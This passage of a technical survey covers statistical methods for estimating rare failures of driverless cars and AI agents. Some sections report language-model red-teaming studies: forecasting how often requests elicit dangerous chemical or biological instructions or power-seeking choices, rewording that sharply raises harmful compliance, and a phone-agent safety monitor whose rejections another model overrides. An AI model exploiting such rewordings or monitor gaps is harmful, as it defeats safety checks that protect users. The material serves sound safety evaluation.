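Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of drives needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100, because the crashes had unequal weights and it took about ten times as many to reach the same precision. In a simulation of a real German roundabout, the number of drives needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. Feng and colleagues claim an overall speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also ran a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual vehicles.

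The counts exclude the simulated driving used to train the network. A developer may be able to train the traffic once and reuse it in several tests, since the same trained traffic also worked on a second driving model, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates match the crash rate in the simulator's natural traffic. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, the method will give the same wrong crash rate as simulating that traffic directly, but in far fewer runs.

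Later work has tried to make the simulated traffic more realistic. *TeraSim* (2025) uses data from real crashes to set how often different dangers arise, so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics. That is an improvement, but a simulator can match the overall rate and still produce too many rear-end collisions and too few pedestrians stepping into the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the trained traffic in a proposed Driving Intelligence Test for driverless cars. A more demanding check would be to predict the crash rate of a commercial fleet and compare the prediction with the fleet's actual record.

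### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) did a similar exercise on a much smaller scale, estimating how often random text would make a language model choose a particular next token. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the text was generated in eight simple ways, such as drawing random tokens from Python code.

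The small scale let them calculate each token's true probability by brute force, using 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and recipe. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain random sampling usually wouldn't produce the token at all in that many runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which made input tokens more frequent if they pushed the model towards the target. The other two, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimated how often that activity would reach the region that produces the target. They did this without searching for an input that produced the target.

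The better of these two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each record of internal activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. From $n$ inputs it produces $n^2$ artificial records, so 65,536 inputs yield about four billion. The method assumes the two parts are independent but only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The simpler extrapolation method barely beat giving the same answer every time. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those answers in practice.

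Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, and give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. A hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would return zero, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash's outputs as random. Any method that has to find an example of the failure would fail on a language model with a similarly well-hidden trigger.

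Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal activity of the same kind of small model. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is usually the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

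All these experiments concern a single output token from a very small model. A harmful action by an agent may take hundreds of tokens and several tool calls, so the results are evidence about the methods more than about any deployed model.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach uses less extreme events that have occurred to estimate the frequency of one that has not. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a dataset. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

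A common measure of a near miss in driving is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. An analyst records the lowest value in each encounter, which is zero if the two collide.

The analyst then chooses a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and studies only the encounters below it. Under fairly general conditions, the distances beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a near miss goes at least $y$ seconds below the threshold is approximately

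$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at a finite value of $y$. Setting $y$ to 1.5 gives the share of near misses that end in a collision.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 falls below 1.5 seconds, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds.

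| $\xi$ | Predicted collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 |

With 100 near misses to fit, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1. Moving $\xi$ by one standard error in either direction gives predictions ranging from one collision in a billion encounters to nearly four in a million, and lowering it by two standard errors gives a predicted rate of zero. In a real fit, $\sigma$ would shift too, but the range would still be about 0.01 to 2.3 collisions per million encounters. More near misses would help, but raising the threshold to get them brings in milder encounters that may not follow the same curve.

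The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent and that the mix of conditions stays the same. Above all, it assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible for a car that tends to brake late, sometimes with a second to spare, sometimes with half a second, and occasionally too late to stop.

Estimating crash risk from near misses, measured by short times to collision, gives the wrong answer for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in a wheelchair and never brakes. The near misses in its record come mostly from pedestrians it did detect, and they are weak evidence about the ones it didn't. Unless a child was in the way, the measure would also have missed the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. It can also overstate risk, because a car that merges precisely into small gaps may have many short times to collision but very few crashes.

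An analyst can check the assumption by predicting how often a common kind of crash happens, such as minor rear-end collisions, and comparing the prediction with the actual count. A close match would support using the method for more serious rear-end collisions, but not for crashes with a different cause.

### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a request that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the next attempt. The paper calls the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Like a near-miss measure, it can show that one request came closer to success than another even when the model refused both.

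They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and assume that in the extreme tail the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. If its slope is $a$ (a negative number) and its intercept is $b$, the score that one request in $n$ exceeds is

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{1}{a}(\log n+b).$$

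For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous request in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. This forecast would be a serious warning, even though a test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures.

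Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, with two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base version of each. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Average factor of error, tail method | Average factor of error, bell curve |
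|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 requests | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one success, from 1,000 requests | 20 | 320 |

The tail method was clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, so the rest must often have been very wrong to produce that average. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

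In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence of instructions or a keyword in it, because the researchers could read its probability directly from the model. A real answer could give the same information in many other words, so they also ran a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, and the forecasts remained accurate.

They also tried to forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, by a model given one of 100,000 sets of standing instructions. When none of the tested instructions made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the tail method's forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not match what an agent would do with real tools.

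The forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and changes tactics breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six, using a line fitted to the same ten points.

### Measuring a model's rare answers

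Measuring a very low elicitation probability by sampling complete answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most probable answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 answers to each.

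They then used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they needed. They created an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that made it comply much more often. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimates matched those from brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000.

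Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimates. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of complying with a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when the request was reworded with the same meaning. Testing only one wording of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from users who choose their own.

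The lowest estimates need caution. One was $5\times10^{-12}$, which a brute-force check with 10,000 answers could neither confirm nor refute. Another was exactly zero, for a request that had a 14% chance of success when reworded. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a language-model grader, whose false alarms can easily outnumber real failures this rare.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately predict the worst result among held-back requests. This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The full set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so the set used for the forecast included other rewordings of nearly every held-back request. The held-back set was also only a little over twice as large as the set used for the forecast.

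*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, so it does not need an unsafe version. Much like splitting, it periodically stops some unfinished answers and continues more copies of those whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. It can miss failures that those signals do not predict.

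### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Nearly all the driving methods depend on a simulator, and running it more times doesn't reduce its errors. A few real trials can correct the estimate if the developer also simulates each of them. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots that handle objects.

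The developer simulates a large number $N$ of situations, and chooses $n$ situations at random in which to run the real robot as well. Let $f$ be the simulated result and $Y$ the real one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected success rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the simulator's estimate, and the second is its average error in the paired trials.

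Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulations. In 100 paired trials, the simulated robot succeeds 84 times and the real one 70 times. Subtracting this 14-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 66%. This is lower than the 70% from the real trials because those 100 situations were slightly easier than average in simulation.

The correction removes the simulator's bias even if the simulator is poor, but the gain in precision depends on how often the simulated and real robots have the same outcome in the same situation. If they disagreed in 18 of the 100 pairs, with only the real robot failing in 16 and only the simulated robot failing in two, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the real trials alone. The 10,000 simulations would then improve precision about as much as 30 extra real trials.

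The developer can also reduce the simulator's influence by multiplying both terms that contain $f$ by a factor below 1. With the best factor and unlimited simulation, the estimate's variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its value with real trials alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. The table shows how many real trials each paired trial then replaces, assuming that simulated and real results have equal variance.

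| Correlation between simulator and reality | With the full correction | With the best factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, using the simulator helps at most as much as running about 10% more real trials, and applying the full correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator. Developers also have to estimate the factor from the paired trials, which loses some precision when there are few pairs.

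Rare failures are even harder to measure. If the simulator and the real robot agree in all 100 pairs, the formula gives the correction an uncertainty of zero, but by the rule of three, the simulator could still miss failures in up to 3% of situations. To show that it misses a failure in fewer than one in a million runs, the developer would need about three million random pairs.

Targeted testing also reduces this number. In the example at the start, the dangerous condition occurs once in 10,000 runs. If the simulator misses no failures in 300 paired trials in that condition, it misses failures in at most 1% of such runs, or one in a million of all runs. Those trials don't measure the simulator's accuracy in any other condition.

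## Supporting safety claims in novel settings

A company that sends an agent to a new city, or gives it to a new group of users, has to rely on a record from somewhere else. How useful that record is depends on what has changed. The agent may meet familiar conditions in new proportions, as when a customer-service agent moves from a shop where one conversation in 100 involves a refund to one where one in five does. It may do worse in a condition that the record covers, such as roadworks, perhaps because crews in the new city use different cones and signs. Or it may meet a condition missing from the record, such as snow.

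Moving an agent to a new setting usually changes how often familiar conditions occur, changes how the agent performs in some of them, and introduces conditions nobody has recorded. If only the frequencies have changed, the company can calculate a new failure rate from the old log. If the agent performs differently in a familiar condition, the company needs new measurements to detect it. For unrecorded conditions, the company can estimate how common they are and try to limit the harm they cause.

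### Reweighting the log

Let $v_c$ be condition $c$'s share of the exposure in the new place. The old log supplies $N_c$ failures over an exposure of $T_c$ in that condition, so the forecast and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{new}}=\sum_c v_c\,\frac{N_c}{T_c},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\sum_c v_c^2\,\frac{N_c}{T_c^2}}.$$

Suppose the example fleet, which averages 1.2 failures per million miles at home, has logged 100 million miles there. Its log would contain about 100 failures in 99.9 million ordinary miles and 20 failures in 100,000 rare miles. The fleet then moves to the city where the rare condition makes up 5% of the driving. Reweighting the log to match that city gives the earlier figure of about 11 failures per million miles, with a standard error of about 2.2.

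Nearly all of that error comes from the 20 rare failures. The rare condition is 50 times as common in the new city, so each of those failures counts 50 times in the forecast, as it would under importance sampling. The fleet could get an equally precise estimate by driving about 2.2 million miles in the new city, which is about 2% of the mileage in the log.

A shorter log can make the forecast far too low. After 10 million miles at home, the fleet would have only 10,000 rare miles and a 14% chance of no failures in them. If there were none, the forecast for the new city would be 0.95 failures per million miles, which is lower than the fleet's true average at home. By the rule of three, 10,000 miles without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as 300 failures per million miles in the rare condition, so the forecast should include an upper bound of about 16 failures per million miles.

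The method assumes that the log includes every condition found in the new place, and that the agent's failure rate in each condition will be the same there. If a condition is missing from the log, its failure rate can't be estimated, and leaving it out of the forecast amounts to assuming it never happens. The second assumption is more plausible when conditions are defined narrowly. "Rain" covers both drizzle and cloudbursts, so if the agent fails more often in cloudbursts, its failure rate in rain will be higher in a city that has more of them, even if it handles each kind of rain as well as before. But splitting rain into finer conditions leaves fewer miles in each, which makes the estimated rates less certain.

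The new mix of driving conditions also needs measuring. If the rare condition made up 7% of the driving instead of 5%, the forecast would rise from 11 to 15.

### Waymo's location-adjusted benchmarks

Waymo uses this method to estimate how often human drivers would crash if they drove where its cars do. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) divided three counties into cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres. They calculated the human crash rate in each cell from police reports and traffic counts, then weighted each rate by the cell's share of 21.9 million driverless Waymo miles.

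In San Francisco this raised the human benchmark from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, an increase of 38%. The increase was 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. The size of the increase also depended on crash severity. The benchmark for serious-injury crashes rose by 47% in San Francisco but hardly changed in Los Angeles.

For San Francisco, Chen and colleagues also reweighted by time of day, using traffic estimates from 2016.

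| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's shares raises the human rate by about 7%. The change is modest, even though the two groups spread their driving quite differently across the day, because the crash rate varies much less between these broad periods than between neighbourhoods.

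Shorter time periods show more variation. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added a new source of data on when people drive. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that only 1.5% of human miles fall between midnight and 4 a.m., when human crash rates are two to six times the average. The share of Waymo's miles driven in those hours is about four times as large. If the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average, adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's driving hours raises it by about 14%.

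Waymo calculates, using benchmarks matched by place, day and hour, that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, and lower crash rates in every period. This partly addresses the concern about driving in the dark, but the cars could still be worse at night than by day, because they are compared with people driving at the same hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that important differences can remain inside a cell, where a quiet lane and a street of nightclubs may share one crash rate. They also had no data on human mileage by weather, so they could not adjust for rain or fog. Differences within a broad category can be large. In Waymo's figures for fatal crashes on ordinary city streets, drivers in Memphis had 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Treating "city streets" as a single condition and applying Boston's rate to Memphis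 would understate the Memphis rate by that factor.

### Predicting Waymo's crash rate in other cities

The same data allow a rough check of whether an agent's own crash rate in one city predicts its rate in another. Waymo has driven farthest in Phoenix, with 92 million miles and 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. One prediction for other cities is that the rate stays at 0.56. Another scales it by the difference in the human benchmarks, assuming that streets where people crash more are also harder for the software.

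| City | Prediction from an unchanged rate | Prediction scaled by human benchmarks | Waymo's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.56 | 1.93 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 0.56 | 1.85 | 0.81 |

The unchanged rate is within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate in every city. The scaled rate is closer only in Los Angeles, and is nearly three times too high in San Francisco. Waymo's risk evidently did not vary between cities in proportion to human drivers' risk, so a human benchmark can be fair for comparing Waymo with people but still predict Waymo's own rate in the next city poorly.

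This is encouraging evidence that an average rate carries over from one city to another, but it isn't a true forecast, because Waymo was driving in all five cities during overlapping periods. Waymo also chose the cities, and an overall injury rate is a weak test of reliability in rare conditions.

### Estimating how often unseen types will occur

A log can't supply a failure rate for a condition that it doesn't contain, but it can indicate how often such conditions will turn up. The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. Sort the encounters in the log into types, and let $N_1$ be the number of types that appear exactly once among $n$ encounters. Then

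$$P(\text{next encounter is of an unseen type})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

We can see why by removing any one encounter from the log and treating it as the next one. Its type would be new only if no other encounter in the log shared it, which is true of exactly $N_1$ of the $n$ encounters.

If 40 types of encounter appear exactly once each in a log of 100,000 encounters, about 0.04% of future encounters will be of types the agent has never met. If the agent failed in all of them, they would add 4 failures per 10,000 encounters. If it otherwise failed once in 10,000 encounters, most of its failures would then come from types missing from its log.

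If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but types may still be missing. For example, a type that makes up 0.003% of encounters has a 5% chance of not appearing among 100,000.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. "Animal on the road" might appear 300 times, while "brown dog on a wet road at dusk" appears once. With fine enough types, every encounter is unique and the estimate reaches 100%. A sensible rule is to separate two situations only if the agent might need to act differently in them. The analyst should also count related encounters as one. If one parade produces 30 encounters with marching bands, counting each of them would make a type that occurred on a single day look familiar.

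The estimate applies only to further encounters from the same source. A hundred thousand encounters in Phoenix may include no snow, so the count of types seen once there can't be used to estimate how often it snows in Minneapolis. Similarly, a log of shoppers asking about deliveries can't be used to estimate how often accountants will ask for something new. The company has to start a new count in the new place. If its first 1,000 encounters there include 25 types seen once, about 2.5% of the next encounters will be of types not yet seen there, whatever the estimate was in the old one.

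### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman argues that driving has so many rare dangers that finding and fixing them one at a time may never make a car safe. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical worlds that differ only in how many types of unsafe surprise exist. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem that appears.

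| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types that appear in the test | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Types that appear exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

Suppose a test of a car turns up about a thousand failures, and all types of failure are equally likely. If there are 100 types, the test finds each about ten times and the fixes work, but if there are 100,000, it finds only about 1% of them, so repairing everything it found removes only about 1% of the car's failures. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because events that are each very rare make up much of the total.

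The two worlds produce the same number of surprises, so a developer who tracked only the failure rate could not tell them apart. The Good–Turing count would distinguish them. If nearly every surprise in the log is the only one of its type, about 99% of future surprises will also be of new types. A company could publish that count without revealing how its software works.

According to Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, while a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole is directing traffic. A car could recognise people, poles and stop signs perfectly and still misread one of these situations. Koopman expects that catching enough edge cases will take at least another decade, if it can be done at all.

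He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that if a car makes a mistake and no equipment is faulty, it has by definition met an edge case. This answers people who excuse a failure by calling it rare, but it doesn't establish how many types of failure there are, and the argument depends on that number.

The strongest reason for optimism is that repairs can generalise. Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair removes a single type of surprise. If each of the 1,000 repairs also removed 50 related types, with no overlap, the developer would eliminate about half of the 100,000 types and the distance between surprises would roughly double. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situation will help. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes one such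 attempt by Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, which searches for rare failures and generates training data aimed at them. But Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that learning from more data is less effective in heavy-tailed situations.

Another reply is that a developer can act on near misses before anyone gets hurt. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that a safety argument could rest on reporting unusual situations aggressively and fixing them quickly. They add that the argument would have to account for a single cause setting off many edge cases at once. It also works only if each surprise gives a warning before it causes an accident. In the world with 100,000 types, most never occur twice during the test, so many of them would give no warning before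 the accident.

The public record suggests that known conditions still need a good deal of work, but it does not show that the tail of rare conditions is thin. About half of Waymo's injury crashes so far are collisions in which one vehicle hit another from behind, a very common type of crash. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many of the incidents in robotaxis' new markets also involve fairly common situations, such as encounters with school buses. However, any one kind of surprise that happens once in 100 billion miles would be unlikely to appear in 271 million miles of driving.

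### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and puts a limit on how often an agent's predictions will be wrong, whatever kind of model produced them. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The developer takes $n$ past predictions that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and measures how far each one missed. To cover at least a share $1-\alpha$ of future cases, the developer chooses the radius

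$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest miss}.$$

The car then treats everywhere within $\hat q$ of its prediction as possibly occupied. With 99 past misses and a target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest miss. The next miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than $\hat q$.

The argument requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, but it doesn't assume a particular distribution of errors. Moving to a new city violates exchangeability, and so does using many moments from the same drive. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in a stream of data undermines simple conformal guarantees.

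### A safety threshold for phone agents

Conformal risk control extends the method from wrong predictions to other kinds of loss. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A separate model, the Guardian, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, another model decides whether to cancel the action, ask the user or have the agent think again.

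To set the threshold, the researchers need $n$ calibration steps for which they know whether the action would be harmful. Let $H(\tau)$ be the number of harmful steps that the threshold would let through. They choose the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{H(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Adding 1 counts the next step as if it were harmful and carried out, so the left-hand side is at least the average harm over all $n+1$ steps. If the steps are exchangeable, the next one has the same expected harm as the average, so its chance of being both harmful and carried out is at most $\alpha$.

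With 1,075 calibration steps and a target of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 52 harmful steps. With n calibration steps, the method can't guarantee a rate below $1/(n+1)$, which here is about 0.1%. Guaranteeing less than one harmful action in a million steps would require a million calibration steps, with none of the harmful ones getting through. Like the rule of three, conformal methods need more data as the target gets stricter.

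In the experiment, the method set the threshold at 0.952. The agent carried out about 90% of the proposed steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and carried out, which is within the 5% target. Another experiment used the same threshold but added the model that handles rejected steps, and the rate rose to 5.67%, above the target. If both experiments used the same 1,075 steps, that model let through about 36 more steps, of which about 35 were harmful. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold, so anything that can overrule a rejection needs its own test.

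The guarantee limits harmful actions as a share of all the steps the agent proposes, including those it doesn't carry out. Feng and colleagues instead write that a user who sets $\alpha$ at 1% can expect no more than 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, a 1% limit allows 2% of the actions it takes to be harmful. On a separate set of 150 deliberately risky tasks, the harmful actions carried out made up 4.37% of all steps but 5.34% of the steps carried out.

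### Shifted inputs and rare conditions

If the new place differs only in its mix of conditions, the developer can weight the calibration steps in the same way as the driving log. Each step gets a weight $w_i$, equal to its condition's share in the new place divided by its share in the calibration set. The weighted rule is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i(\tau)+w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha,$$

where $L_i(\tau)$ is 1 if step $i$ is harmful and gets through, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight.

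Suppose a banking app accounts for 2% of 1,000 calibration steps but will account for 20% of use. Each of its steps gets a weight of 10, and the lowest harm rate the method can guarantee rises from 0.1% to 1%. An app missing from the calibration set has no steps to weight. Feng and colleagues weight by app and cap the weights to keep the result stable, but they don't claim that this restores the full guarantee.

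Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. Under a 1% limit, an agent could do harm every time it met a condition that makes up 0.1% of steps, because that would account for only a tenth of the limit. The harm rate in a condition with share $w_c$ can be as high as $\alpha/w_c$, which is the same loose upper bound that a fleet average gives for a condition-specific rate. A 5% limit therefore doesn't constrain the harm rate in any condition that makes up less than 5% of use.

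The developer can calibrate separately in each important condition. A 1% limit then requires at least 99 calibration steps in each condition, with no harmful steps getting through. Separate calibration isn't possible for conditions nobody has listed. Statisticians have also proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every possible condition without further assumptions.

### Detecting novelty and falling back

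An agent doesn't have to handle every unfamiliar situation if it can recognise that it is in one and do something safe. A car might slow down, pull over or ask a remote assistant, and a software agent might stop and ask before deleting anything. If $u$ is the share of encounters that are novel, $m$ the chance that the agent misses the novelty and $h$ the chance of harm when it does, then

$$\text{residual risk}=u\times m\times h+\text{risk of the fallback}.$$

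The fallback has its own risks. A car that stops suddenly may get hit from behind, and it will sometimes stop for a false alarm. Suppose 0.04% of encounters are novel, 20% of those the system misses cause harm, and one fallback in 1,000 causes harm.

| Detector | Novelties missed | False alarms | Harm from missed novelties, per million encounters | Harm from fallbacks, per million encounters | Total |
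|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Very sensitive | 2% | 3% | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The very sensitive detector misses far fewer novelties but causes more than twice as much total harm, because familiar encounters are so common that the harm from false alarms far outweighs all other harm. A developer who reports only how many novelties each detector catches will choose the more harmful one.

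Measuring $m$ is the hardest part. The developer can leave a known type of situation out of training and check whether the agent flags it as unfamiliar, but this only tests situations that somebody has thought of. Koopman stresses that learned systems tend to be overconfident in cases they have not trained on.

If the car does request help, the remote assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the situation, and give the right answer. In one of the Austin school-bus cases, the car detected its own uncertainty and stopped, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

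The fallback also becomes riskier when many cars need it at once. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's power cut. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 makes one request per hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer, about eight assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants.

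Some protections work without recognising that a situation is new. In a 2018 talk, Koopman describes pairing a learned "doer", which decides what to do, with a simple hand-written "checker", which blocks any action outside limits that engineers have shown to be safe. The checker can enforce a speed limit even in an unforeseen situation, but it can't protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed, and Koopman identifies perception as the part of a driverless car that this design doesn't readily solve. For software agents, Pan and colleagues recommend separate permission checks that the agent cannot waive.

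They also count an agent as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the matter to a person. That is sensible if the developer reports how often this happens, because otherwise an agent that referred everything to its user would have a perfect record.

### Carrying confidence to a new place

An assessor can use conservative Bayesian methods to carry confidence in an agent over to a new place, as with a new software version. If the assessor is 96% confident that the agent fails at most once per 10 million miles in its old city, and 90% confident that it will do no worse in the new one, the assessor can be at least 86% confident that it will meet the same standard there.

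More driving in the old city can raise the 96% but not the 90%, so even a perfect record there would leave the guaranteed confidence in the new city at no more than 90%. Adding the old miles to the new ones would hide this limit. For example, a hundred million failure-free miles elsewhere would give a bound of 0.03 failures per million miles in a city where the agent had never driven.

Failure-free driving in the new city can raise confidence further. With a starting confidence of 86% and a million failure-free miles there, the worst-case formula for a clean record guarantees 94% confidence that the rate is at most one per million. If the assessor had been only 50% confident that the new city was no worse, the same driving would guarantee 68% confidence, and reaching 93% would take about three million failure-free miles.

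Earlier moves to new settings can help justify the assessor's confidence. Waymo's injury-crash rate in Phoenix has been compared with its rate in four other cities. The rate was higher in all of them except Austin, though chance could explain the small difference in San Francisco. A claim that the rate would be no more than twice that in Phoenix would have held in all four cities, but four successes are a short record. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives this claim a five in six chance of holding in the next city. That estimate assumes the next city resembles the others, which would be hard to defend for Minneapolis in January.

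### Staged release

A company can limit the harm from a wrong forecast by starting small. For the example fleet, it might first send supervised cars to measure the mix of conditions and count the types they encounter. It could then run a few driverless cars on some streets at some hours, and expand only if the results match the forecast.

At 11 failures per million miles, the expected number of failures in the fleet's first 500,000 miles is 5.5. The probability of 11 or more is about 2.5%, or slightly higher after allowing for uncertainty in the forecast. That many failures would be good reason to stop and find out whether the log had missed a condition or a rate had not carried over. If the true rate were 30 per million, the fleet would have about an 88% chance of reaching 11 failures.

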